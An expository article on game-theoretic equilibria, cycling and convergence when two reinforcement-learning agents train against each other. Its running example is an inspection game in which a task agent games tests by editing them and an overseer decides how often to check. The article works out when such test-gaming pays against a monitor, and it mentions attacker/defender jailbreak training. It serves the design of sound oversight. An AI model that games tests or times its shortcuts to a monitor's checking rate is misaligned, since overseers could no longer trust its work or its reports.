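# Equilibria and non-convergence when two reinforcement learning agents adapt to each other

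## Two learning agents in one environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. The classical theory covers one agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. When two agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on the other's behaviour, which changes as the other learns. Their behaviour may stabilise, or they may keep adjusting to each other for as long as training runs.

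AI developers now train pairs of learning agents. In some pairs, a task policy does a job while a safety policy learns to check or override it. In others, an attacking model learns to write prompts that defeat a defending model's safeguards while the defender learns to resist them, or a model learns to satisfy a judge that is still in training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, for example, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to solve programming problems and a second to write tests that expose the first one's bugs.

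### From one agent to two

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The reward is the number that the environment returns after an action. The value of a policy is the average total reward it collects from a given state onward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards more. A policy-gradient method improves the policy by adjusting its parameters directly. It runs the policy, uses the sampled episodes to estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the value, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the value.

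With one agent, the standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. Under these conditions, the agent can learn the optimal value of each state by starting with any guesses and repeatedly replacing each one with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard argument that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the largest error shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so the guesses converge to the optimal values whatever the initial guesses were. A policy that always picks the best action under these values is optimal, so the agent never needs to randomise.

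A Markov game extends the model to several agents. (Game theorists call it a stochastic game; Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s.) For two agents it consists of:

- a set of states S, with a probability for each state in which play can begin;
- a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents choose a₁ and a₂ in state s;
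- two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, each of which depends on the state and on both actions;
- the discount factor γ.

Both agents observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. Each has its own value function, which depends on both policies, so training no longer has a single objective to maximize.

The relationship between the two reward functions matters a great deal. In a zero-sum game, R₂ = −R₁, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in Go. In a shared-reward game, R₁ = R₂, so the agents have the same objective, but they can still fail to coordinate on the best way to reach it. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. A worker and a checker usually play a general-sum game, because their rewards conflict on some outcomes and agree on others.

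### The inspection game

An inspection game with one state and one step is enough to show the difficulty numerically. In inspection games, as von Stengel (2014) describes them in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector with limited resources verifies that someone with an incentive to break a rule is following it. These games were first used to analyze arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their later use in auditing and environmental surveillance.

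Here the rule-breaker is a task agent that can take a shortcut, for instance by editing a failing test when it should be fixing the code. The inspector is an overseer that can check the work. The task agent takes the shortcut with probability p, and the overseer checks with probability q, each without seeing the other's choice. Complying pays the task agent 0, an unchecked shortcut pays it 1, and a checked one costs it 3. A check costs the overseer 1, and a missed shortcut costs it 4. Each cell gives the task agent's payoff first:

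| | Overseer does not check | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent complies | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Task agent takes the shortcut | 1, −4 | −3, −1 |

A check in this version always catches a shortcut. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also covers inspections that only sometimes catch a violator.

The task agent's payoff is 0 unless it takes the shortcut, so its expected payoff is p[(1 − q) − 3q] = p(1 − 4q). The overseer loses 1 whenever it checks and 4 whenever it misses a shortcut, so its expected payoff is −q − 4p(1 − q) = −q − 4p + 4pq. The two agents' payoffs sum to 0, −1, −3 and −4 in the four cells, so the game is general-sum.

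Under the operational definition used by Agarwal and colleagues, a training signal gives an agent an incentive toward a behaviour when the signal locally raises that behaviour's probability. This definition also fits the game here, and references to gains and incentives imply nothing about what a model thinks.

### Why a learning partner breaks the guarantee

The simplest way to train two agents is independent learning, which runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on each. Each agent updates from its own experience and treats the other as part of the environment. This approach is attractive because it scales well, since the agents need no communication or central coordinator. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies a strict form in which neither agent observes the other's policy, losses, value function or random numbers.

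Suppose first that the overseer does not learn, so the task agent faces an ordinary decision problem. With q fixed at 0.1, the task agent's payoff is 0.6p, which increases with p, so a policy-gradient method converges to p = 1. With q fixed at 0.5, the payoff is −p, and the same method converges to p = 0.

The same holds in any Markov game. If agent 2 keeps a fixed policy π₂, agent 1 faces a Markov decision process with the transition rule

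P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over agent 2's actions a₂,

and agent 1's rewards average over a₂ in the same way. Agent 2 has become a source of fixed randomness, like dice. Garrido-Merchán adds that the optimal policy of this process is exactly a best response to π₂, meaning a policy that earns the most possible against it. So far the single-agent guarantee applies in full.

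Suppose instead that both agents learn, starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 and taking simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1. The slope of the task agent's payoff in p is 1 − 4q, which is initially 0.6, and the slope of the overseer's payoff in q is 4p − 1, which is initially 1. The first update moves p to 0.56 and q to 0.2, which lowers the task agent's slope to 0.2. The second moves p to 0.58 and q to 0.324, and the slope falls to about −0.3. The shortcut is now a loss for the task agent, although the payoff table has not changed. Each of the task agent's steps was an improvement against the overseer's q before the update, but the overseer changed q in the same update.

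In terms of the formula, π₂ changes after every update, so P₁ and agent 1's averaged rewards change with it. The literature calls this non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán draws out three consequences:

- The answer that the value updates are closing in on moves while they approach it, so even unlimited data does not guarantee convergence.
- Stored experience goes stale, because it records play against a partner that no longer exists. This matters for the many algorithms that reuse old episodes.
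- The learned values average over a changing mix of partners, and so describe no fixed game.

A common remedy is to train with a value estimate that takes both agents' actions as input. This helps with the third problem but not the first two, since the two policies are still changing. Yorulmaz and colleagues stress that in environments with many states, the partner's policy also affects which states come up later. An agent comparing two of its own policies must therefore compare two sequences of future states, both of which shift as the partner learns.

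Training the agents in turns does not remove the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues update their solver while the auditor is frozen, then the auditor while the solver is frozen, because updating two language models at once requires a lot of computing resources. The learner faces a fixed partner within each phase, but that partner has changed by the learner's next turn.

### Best responses and the equilibrium

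If two learners do come to rest, the natural candidate for the resting place is a Nash equilibrium: a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other. Freeze either policy, run improvement on the other, and the second agent finds nothing to gain. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one such pair, provided that the agents may randomise. (Other equilibrium concepts ask for less, and some learning rules reach those more easily.)

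In the inspection game, the best responses follow from the two slopes. The task agent earns most by always taking the shortcut when q is below 1/4 and never taking it when q is above 1/4. At q = 1/4, it earns 0 whatever p is. The overseer earns most by never checking when p is below 1/4 and always checking when p is above 1/4. At p = 1/4, it earns the same whatever q is.

The only Nash equilibrium is p = q = 1/4. If p = 0, the overseer's best response is never to check, and the task agent then gains by switching to p = 1. If p = 1, the overseer's best response is always to check, and the task agent then gains by switching to p = 0. In equilibrium, p must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1. Such a p can be a best response only if the task agent's slope is zero, which requires q = 1/4. Since this q also lies strictly between 0 and 1, the overseer's slope must be zero too, which requires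 p = 1/4. At this equilibrium, the task agent's payoff is 0 and the overseer's is −1/4 − 1 + 1/4 = −1.

This circular pattern of best responses is typical of inspection games, and von Stengel uses it to explain why they have mixed equilibria. Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of a solver and an auditor. The only equilibrium there is also mixed, and the learners do not in general converge to it.

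This equilibrium is a poor outcome for the overseer, which would earn 0 if the task agent complied and nobody checked. That pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because the task agent could then gain 1 by taking the shortcut. Each agent's equilibrium probability depends on the other agent's payoffs. If the penalty for a checked shortcut rises from 3 to 9, q falls to 1/10 and p stays at 1/4, so the probability of a missed shortcut rises from about 19% to 22.5%. Halving the cost of a check halves p. Neither agent's own payoff keeps it at the equilibrium. While q is 1/4, the task agent earns 0 at any p, so its gradient does not push p back if it drifts.

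Although the game is general-sum, it has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Adding q to the task agent's payoff and 3p to the overseer's makes the two payoffs sum to zero for all p and q. Neither addition depends on the choice of the agent receiving it, so the slope of each agent's payoff with respect to its own choice stays the same, and so do its best responses. Results about gradient learning in zero-sum games therefore carry over to this one.

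### The final policies and their average

Training produces a sequence of policy pairs, one after each update. The last iterate is the final pair, and the time average is the average of all the pairs in the sequence. When single-agent training converges, the last iterate and the time average approach the same policy, so few people need to distinguish them.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that classical convergence results for self-play mostly concern the average of the policies over time. When two agents use any of a large class of standard learning rules in a zero-sum game, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the policies themselves may cycle or even behave chaotically.

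Suppose a training run of the inspection game keeps passing through four pairs (p, q), spending equal time at each: (0.45, 0.25), (0.25, 0.45), (0.05, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.05). Their average is the equilibrium, (0.25, 0.25). Across the whole run, the overseer misses a shortcut in about 19% of episodes, the same rate as at equilibrium. But if training stops at the first pair, the deployed system misses one in about 34% of episodes. If it stops at the fourth, the overseer checks only one time in twenty, and a shortcut is worth 0.8 to any task policy that keeps learning against that overseer.

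Exploitability measures the gap as the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. At (0.45, 0.25), the task agent could gain nothing, but the overseer could raise its payoff from −1.6 to −1 by always checking, so the exploitability is 0.6. The averaged pair has an exploitability of 0.

In the inspection game, deploying the time average only requires recording two numbers. A language model's policy depends on billions of weights, and averaging those weights across checkpoints does not average the checkpoints' action probabilities. A developer would instead have to keep the checkpoints and draw one at random for each use. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reject this approach for language models because it requires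 enormous storage and computation, and they list last-iterate convergence as a requirement for deployment. Developers normally ship the final checkpoint, so a theorem about the average does not guarantee anything about the model that users receive.

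## Which equilibrium a training run could settle on

A Nash equilibrium assumes that both agents choose at the same time, randomise independently and pick the best of all their policies. Training runs often break one of these assumptions. One policy may train to convergence between single updates of the other, both may use the same random seed, or an exploration bonus may keep both policies noisy. Game theory has an equilibrium concept for each case, and in the inspection game their payoffs differ a lot.

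### Minimax equilibrium

Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for agent 1's expected payoff. The most that agent 1 can guarantee itself, whatever agent 2 does, is

max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) ].

In a zero-sum game, the lowest payoff to which agent 2 can hold agent 1 is the minimum over π₂ of the maximum over π₁ of agent 1's payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in every finite zero-sum game, this equals the maximum over π₁ of the minimum over π₂. A minimax equilibrium is a pair of policies that achieve this common value, and Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that these pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria of the zero-sum game.

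Self-play in Go or poker aims at a minimax equilibrium, as does training a controller against a worst-case disturbance. All the equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and a policy from one equilibrium remains optimal against an opponent's policy from another. A minimax policy also guarantees the same minimum expected payoff against opponents that were not part of training.

In a general-sum game, the policies that guarantee each agent its best worst-case payoff need not form an equilibrium. In the inspection game, the task agent can guarantee itself 0 by always complying, and the overseer can guarantee itself −1 by always checking. These are also their Nash payoffs, but the two policies together are not an equilibrium, because the overseer would do better by not checking a task agent that always complies.

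### Stackelberg equilibrium

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then plays a best response to it. If BR₂(π₁) is the set of best responses to π₁, the leader chooses

π₁ to maximise u₁(π₁, π₂), with π₂ in BR₂(π₁).

When the follower has several best responses, the usual convention picks the one that is best for the leader.

Suppose the overseer leads by committing to a checking rate q. If q is below 1/4, the task agent's best response is always to take the shortcut, and the overseer's payoff is −4 + 3q, which is below −3.25. If q is above 1/4, the task agent complies and the overseer's only loss comes from checking, so its payoff is −q. The overseer therefore does best by committing to a rate just over 1/4, for a payoff of about −0.25.

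Now suppose the task agent leads. If it commits to taking the shortcut with probability p below 1/4, the overseer's best response is never to check, and the task agent gets p. If p is above 1/4, the overseer always checks and the task agent gets −3p. The task agent therefore does best by committing to a probability just under 1/4.

| Who commits | p (shortcut) | q (check) | Task agent's payoff | Overseer's payoff | Episodes with a missed shortcut |
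|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1 | about 19% |
| Overseer | 0 | just over 1/4 | 0 | about −0.25 | 0% |
| Task agent | just under 1/4 | 0 | about +0.25 | about −1 | about 25% |

The overseer checks at almost the same rate in the first two rows. Von Stengel proves that this holds for a whole class of two-by-two inspection games. The inspector commits to its Nash inspection rate, the other side complies, and the inspector's payoff is the only one that changes. He extends the result to an inspector that must spread a limited number of inspections over many periods. There the other side complies until the inspections run out, then starts violating.

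All of the gain comes from committing to a mixture. An overseer that could commit only to "always check" or "never check" would get −1 at best, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture differs from drawing an action at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the follower sees the result of the draw. So the task policy must have no way to tell which episodes the overseer will check.

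The optimum also sits on the edge of a cliff. At q = 0.30 the overseer gets −0.30, but at q = 0.24 it gets −3.28. A margin above 1/4 costs little and a shortfall costs a great deal. Gradient descent on the leader's side handles this badly. If the leader has parameters ψ and the follower's trained parameters are φ*(ψ), the leader's full gradient is

∂u₁/∂ψ + (dφ*/dψ) · ∂u₁/∂φ.

According to Garrido-Merchán, an agent is a leader if it includes the second term, which an agent in simultaneous training leaves out. But in the inspection game the follower's response is a step function, so this term is zero everywhere except at the step. For any q above 1/4, the overseer's slope is −1, so training lowers q until the task agent switches to shortcuts.

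Nested training aims at a Stackelberg equilibrium. The follower trains to convergence in an inner loop, and the leader updates slowly in an outer loop that scores it against the trained follower. However, the leader has to stick to the policy it commits to. An overseer that keeps learning will check less and less once the task agent complies. A developer can avoid this by fixing the checking rate outside the training process.

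The order of commitment is therefore a design choice, and the wrong order helps the agent that the designer did not mean to help. Von Stengel considers only leadership by the inspector, because someone with a duty to obey the rules cannot openly announce violations. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, let either side lead, and their enforcer must choose between committing first and waiting to see how much non-compliance there is. Von Stengel's restriction on announcing violations does not apply to software. A task policy leads, even if nobody intended it to, when it is trained in the outer loop and scored against an overseer that retrains after each of its updates.

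### Subgame perfect equilibrium

When one agent moves after seeing the other's move, the Nash condition is too weak because it does not constrain how the second mover would respond to first moves that never happen. Suppose the overseer publicly commits to some q, and the task agent's policy is to comply if q = 1 and take the shortcut otherwise. The overseer's best choice against this policy is q = 1, which gives it a payoff of −1, and the task agent's best response is then to comply. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, but the equilibrium depends on the task agent taking the shortcut at, say, q = 0.5, where doing so would leave it 1 worse off than complying.

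A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring a best response after every possible first move. When the overseer moves first, the only such equilibrium is the Stackelberg outcome. The requirement is the same as Bellman's principle in single-agent reinforcement learning, that an optimal policy must be optimal from every state, including states it never visits.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use subgame perfection as the target for training a language model against jailbreaks. An attacker π_A writes a prompt y, and a defender π_D reads it and responds. Their equilibrium has two conditions:

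- for every possible prompt y, the defender's response distribution π_D(· | y) maximises its expected reward;
- the attacker's prompts maximise the attacker's expected reward, given those responses.

A Nash equilibrium would require the defender to respond well only to the prompts the attacker actually sends. The stronger condition suits a defender that will face other attackers after deployment, and it lets Wen and colleagues prove a safety property for every prompt instead of on average. Their training only approximates this condition. The defender trains on prompts from the current attacker, so its answers to all other prompts depend on how well it generalises.

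### Correlated equilibria and regret

Two agents that share a source of randomness can coordinate in ways that independent agents cannot. Let σ be a probability distribution over pairs of actions. A shared signal draws a pair (a₁, a₂) from σ and recommends to each agent its own part. Then σ is a correlated equilibrium if neither agent can gain by applying any rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others:

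E[u₁(φ(a₁), a₂)] ≤ E[u₁(a₁, a₂)], and likewise for agent 2.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that neither agent expects to gain by ignoring the signal and playing one fixed action, chosen before it sees any recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán works through the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The mixed Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of about 9.3. A signal that directs both drivers to swerve half the time, and each driver alone to go straight a quarter of the time, raises the total to 10.5, and neither driver gains by disobeying it.

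In the inspection game, a signal adds no new equilibrium. Let w be the probability of "comply, no check", x of "comply, check", y of "shortcut, check" and z of "shortcut, no check". The four conditions for obeying the signal are w ≤ 3x, x ≤ 3y, 3y ≤ z and 3z ≤ w. Together they give w ≤ 3x ≤ 9y ≤ 3z ≤ w, so all four must hold with equality. The only solution is w = 9/16, x = z = 3/16 and y = 1/16, which is the distribution two independent agents produce at p = q = 1/4. Coarse correlated equilibria add nothing either, because they are the same as correlated equilibria when each agent has only two actions.

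These concepts matter for training because of their link to regret. An agent's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight:

Reg₁(T) = max over a′ of Σ [ u₁(a′, a₂ᵗ) − u₁(a₁ᵗ, a₂ᵗ) ], summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

Let σ be the record of play, the fraction of rounds in which each pair of actions occurred. Then Reg₁(T)/T is the most that agent 1 could gain under σ by switching to a fixed action, and the coarse condition requires this to be at most zero. So if average regret vanishes for both agents, σ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Swap regret compares an agent's play with every replacement rule φ, and if average swap regret vanishes for both agents, σ approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

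This result applies to the agents' joint record. Averaging each agent's policy separately discards the correlation, and outside zero-sum games the separate averages need not form any kind of equilibrium. The proofs of vanishing regret cover particular rules, such as gradient steps of shrinking size on a table of probabilities, and do not automatically carry over to neural networks, so Garrido-Merchán goes too far in attributing vanishing regret to every policy-gradient method. The argument is also harder to apply to games with many states, because a different policy would have led to different states. Several methods do compute coarse correlated equilibria for such games, but Yorulmaz and colleagues point out that the agents must then draw a common index into the training history whenever they act.

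### Local Nash equilibrium

A gradient compares a policy only with its close neighbours, so it can confirm at most a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by a small change to its own parameters. An agent might still get a much higher return from a very different policy.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, use the differential Nash equilibrium, a version of local Nash equilibrium that can be checked with derivatives. At such an equilibrium, each agent's payoff has zero slope and strictly negative curvature in that agent's own parameters. In almost all smooth games, every local Nash equilibrium is also a differential one. The inspection game is an exception, because each agent's payoff is linear in that agent's own probability and so has no curvature.

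They prove that equilibria and the resting points of gradient learning can fail to match in either direction. Some Nash equilibria repel simultaneous gradient steps, so runs from almost every starting point miss them. Learning can also converge to a pair that is not an equilibrium at all. Suppose agent 1 controls a number x, agent 2 controls y, and the payoffs are

u₁ = x²/2 − 2xy and u₂ = 2xy − 3y²/2.

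In one example, agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y, and the slopes of their payoffs in their own variables are x − 2y and 2x − 3y. Small simultaneous gradient steps converge to x = y = 0. With y fixed at 0, agent 1's payoff is x²/2, so x = 0 is its worst choice. The pair is stable only because agent 2 reacts. If x rises, y moves toward 2x/3, where agent 1's slope is −x/3, and x comes back down. If a developer froze agent 2 and kept training agent 1, agent 1 would move away from x = 0.

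### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, better actions are more likely but not certain. In the standard version, each agent's probabilities satisfy

π₁(a) = exp(λ u₁(a, π₂)) / Σ exp(λ u₁(b, π₂)), summed over agent 1's actions b,

and likewise for agent 2. At λ = 0 both agents choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows the solutions approach Nash equilibria. The same formula gives the best response of an agent that receives a bonus of 1/λ times the entropy (randomness) of its policy. Training with a fixed entropy bonus therefore aims at a quantal response equilibrium. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting version acts similarly, with that version in place of uniform choice.

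Solving the two equations for the inspection game gives p ≈ 0.26 and q ≈ 0.51 at λ = 1, p ≈ 0.21 and q ≈ 0.32 at λ = 5, and p ≈ 0.24 and q ≈ 0.26 at λ = 20. The overseer's checking rate, q, is above 1/4 in all three cases because the task agent's shortcut rate, p, is below 1/2. A noisy task agent takes the shortcut less than half the time only if the shortcut loses on average, which requires q > 1/4. At λ = 5 the overseer's payoff is about −0.89, slightly better than its Nash payoff.

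### What an equilibrium does not promise

An equilibrium can be bad for both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting is the better reply to either action, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 1.

A game may also have several equilibria with very different payoffs. Suppose two agents each choose one of two meeting places. If they meet at the first place, one agent gets 2 and the other gets 1. At the second place these payoffs are swapped, and if the agents miss each other, both get nothing. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random, miss each other 5/9 of the time and get 2/3 each on average. A report that training "converged to a Nash equilibrium" would be true whichever of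 the three the agents reached.

Memory adds more equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where policies can condition on past play, both agents can cooperate until one defects and then defect forever. With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so this pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when γ is at least 1/2. Garrido-Merchán concludes that if agents in an experiment defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6, the difference reflects this threshold and not a property of the learning algorithm.

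A coarse correlated equilibrium can include an action that is worse than another whatever the partner does. For example, two agents might each get 1 for matching on X or on Y and 0 otherwise, with the first agent also having an action X′ that works like X but always earns 0.1 less. If a signal produces (Y, Y) half the time and (X′, X) the other half, the first agent averages 0.95, while any fixed action would earn it at most 0.5, so the coarse condition holds. A correlated equilibrium excludes X′ because replacing it with X is an allowed deviation. A learning rule that weights actions exponentially by their accumulated payoff will also drop X′, which falls another 0.1 behind X each round, but vanishing regret alone does not guarantee this.

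### Is Nash equilibrium the right target?

Nash equilibrium is a reasonable target in general-sum games. Every finite game has one, the agents need no shared signal to play it, and exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain by retraining while the other's policy stays fixed, which matters when different companies control the two agents.

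Garrido-Merchán argues that Nash equilibrium is a good consistency condition but a poor target. He objects that a game can have many Nash equilibria, that they can leave both agents with less payoff than they could have had, and that the concept includes no account of how the agents would arrive at the same one. Designers usually want something else, such as high total payoff or robustness. Equilibria can also be hard to compute, and many learning rules do not reach them. He adds that no one has yet answered a 2007 complaint by Yoav Shoham and colleagues that research on multi-agent learning often fails to state its question.

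These objections are much weaker in zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy guarantees an agent at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. They are strong in the inspection game. An overseer at q = 1/4 gets −1/4 − 3p, which is −1 at equilibrium but falls to −3.25 if the task agent drifts to p = 1, and the task agent's own payoff doesn't change as it drifts. Always checking would also give the overseer −1, whatever the task agent does. A developer who wants few missed shortcuts and few checks does better to fix the checking rate somewhat above 1/4 and let only the task policy learn.

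## Why play circles an equilibrium while its average settles

If both agents in the inspection game keep learning by gradient steps, p and q circle the point where both equal 1/4, unless they start there. Their averages over the run approach 1/4. The game is simple enough that we can solve for this motion exactly.

### The circle in the inspection game

Let x = p − 1/4 and y = q − 1/4 measure how far each probability is from equilibrium. The slope of the task agent's payoff, 1 − 4q, is then −4y, and the slope of the overseer's, 4p − 1, is 4x. When the steps are very small, gradient learning follows

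dx/dt = −4y and dy/dt = 4x,

where t, the training time, is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−4y) + 2y(4x), which is zero. The pair therefore keeps its distance and moves around a circle. One lap takes 2π/4 ≈ 1.57 units of training time, or about 31 updates with steps of 0.05.

Suppose training starts with a shortcut rate of p = 1/2 and a checking rate of q = 1/4. Shortcuts are common, so the overseer checks more, which pushes p down. By the time p has fallen to 1/4, q has climbed to 1/2, so p keeps falling and reaches 0 a quarter of a lap later. While p is below 1/4, the overseer checks less and less. Once q drops below 1/4, shortcuts are worth taking again and p rises. On every lap, the shortcut rate swings between 0 and 50% and averages 25%. The rate of missed shortcuts swings between 0 and about 41%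 and averages about 19%.

The same equations explain why the averages settle. The first one gives y = −(1/4)dx/dt, so the average of y over a run of length T is [x(0) − x(T)]/(4T). On this circle x never changes by more than 1/2, so the average of q is within 1/(8T) of 1/4. The average of each rate, checking or shortcut, settles because the other rate stays within bounds, even if neither rate settles.

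Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, work out which two-action games behave like this. Let a be the amount by which agent 1's slope changes per unit of agent 2's probability, and b the same for agent 2. In the inspection game a = −4 and b = 4. The motion depends on the product ab:

- If ab is negative, the pair moves on ellipses around the point where both slopes are zero. If that point is inside the square of possible probabilities, the motion never stops. If it is outside the square or on its edge, learning converges.
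- If ab is positive, learning runs to the edge of the square and stops there. In the meeting-place game a and b are both 3, so the agents end up at one of the two places. In the prisoner's dilemma both are −1, and learning ends with both agents defecting.
- If ab is zero, at least one agent's slope never changes sign, and learning again ends on the edge.

Their main theorem is that either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or each agent's average payoff converges to its payoff at such an equilibrium. When play follows an ellipse, x, y and xy each average zero over a lap, so each agent's average payoff equals its equilibrium payoff. In the inspection game, the task agent averages 0 and the overseer averages −1, which are their equilibrium payoffs.

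The largest circle that fits in the inspection game has radius 1/4 and touches p = 0 and q = 0. A pair that starts outside this circle runs into an edge and ends up on the circle, which is the widest swing that can repeat. From p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, for example, the pair reaches p = 0 when q is 0.4, stays at p = 0 until q has fallen to 0.25, and then follows the largest circle.

### Finite steps and the order of updates

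Real training takes finite steps, and a step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. With simultaneous steps of size η, the new values are x − 4ηy and y + 4ηx, and the sum of their squares is (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²). At η = 0.05, the radius grows by a factor of √1.04 ≈ 1.0198 per step. A run that starts 0.05 from the equilibrium is 0.25 away after about 82 steps, or roughly two and a half laps.

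Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. Each lap multiplies the radius by about 1.87 at η = 0.05 and by about 1.37 at η = 0.025. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, describe an earlier proof by Bailey and Piliouras that a large family of learning rules drifts away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games. The proof holds even if the agents use different step sizes or different rules within the family.

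Once the spiral reaches the edge of the square, the limits on p and q stop it from growing. If each probability resets to 0 whenever a step would make it negative, a simulation at η = 0.05 settles into a loop where p swings between 0 and about 54% and q between 0 and about 59%. The averages over this loop, about 24% and 28%, are slightly off the equilibrium because the resets break the exact cancellation around a lap. Singh and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink over time, for example in proportion to k^(−2/3) at step k, so that learning comes to resemble the continuous motion.

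The order of the updates matters more than one might expect. Suppose the task agent takes its step first and the overseer then responds to the new p:

x_new = x − 4ηy, and then y_new = y + 4η·x_new.

This small change stops the outward drift. Substituting the two updates shows that x² + y² − 4ηxy now has the same value after every round. At η = 0.05, a run that starts 0.05 from the equilibrium always stays between about 0.048 and 0.053 from it. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version for zero-sum games with payoff x·Ay, where x and y are unconstrained vectors of any dimension. The agents cycle as long as the geometric mean of their step sizes is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. In the inspection game, this allows steps below 0.5.

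Bailey and colleagues took the idea of alternating updates from physics. Gradient learning in these games follows the same kind of equations as a frictionless spring, and physicists have long known that updating position and velocity in turn preserves the energy much better than updating both at once. Alternation is also common when developers train neural networks, because it saves them from storing the previous parameters.

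Alternation improves the averages too. Bailey and colleagues show that an agent's total regret against any fixed strategy is at most the squared distance between that strategy and the agent's starting point, divided by the step size. Regret here counts each of the other agent's strategies twice, once for each agent's update. The bound holds whatever the other agent does and however long training runs. With simultaneous steps, the best known bounds on total regret grow with the square root of the number of rounds, T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) extends the analysis to strategies that must stay within limits, such as probabilities, and obtains averages whose error falls in proportion to 1/T. One version of its algorithm finds a suitable step size by halving it whenever a running total of error terms exceeds a fixed bound.

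Giving the agents different learning rates does not stop the cycling. If the task agent learns at rate η₁ and the overseer at rate η₂, the continuous motion conserves x²/η₁ + y²/η₂, so the circle becomes an ellipse. An overseer that learns four times as fast as the task agent swings twice as far, and each lap takes half as long as it would if both agents learned at rate η₁. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, find larger effects in games that have a stable equilibrium, where unequal rates change how fast learning converges and which starting points lead to the equilibrium. In the inspection game, learning does not converge to the equilibrium from any other starting point, whatever the rates.

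### Hill-climbing and rotation in larger games

The same analysis applies to policies with millions of parameters. Put the parameters of both agents into one list w, and let v(w) be the list of directions in which the agents move, each following the slope of its own payoff. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j records how much the slope for parameter i changes when parameter j increases. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, split it into two parts,

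J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. S is symmetric, so entry (i, j) equals entry (j, i). A is antisymmetric, so the two entries have opposite signs.

Near an equilibrium, the displacement z from it changes at the rate Jz, so the squared distance changes at the rate 2zᵀJz. The antisymmetric part A can turn the displacement but doesn't directly change its length, because zᵀAz is always zero. All movement toward or away from the equilibrium therefore comes from the symmetric part S.

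For the inspection game, J has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0). The diagonal entries are zero because each agent's payoff is linear in its own probability. The other two are opposites, so S is zero and only rotation remains. In every zero-sum game, the entries that link the agents are opposites because agent 2's payoff is the negative of agent 1's, so an inward pull can come only from the curvature of each agent's payoff in its own parameters.

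With a shared reward, the linking entries are equal and A is zero. More generally, A is zero exactly when the game has a potential function, a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own value whenever that agent alone changes policy. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the convergence analysis is then the same as for ordinary gradient learning with a single objective. If S is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. Such games conserve a quantity like x² + y². Descending on that quantity leads straight to the equilibrium, and Letcher and colleagues use this fact to design a corrected update rule.

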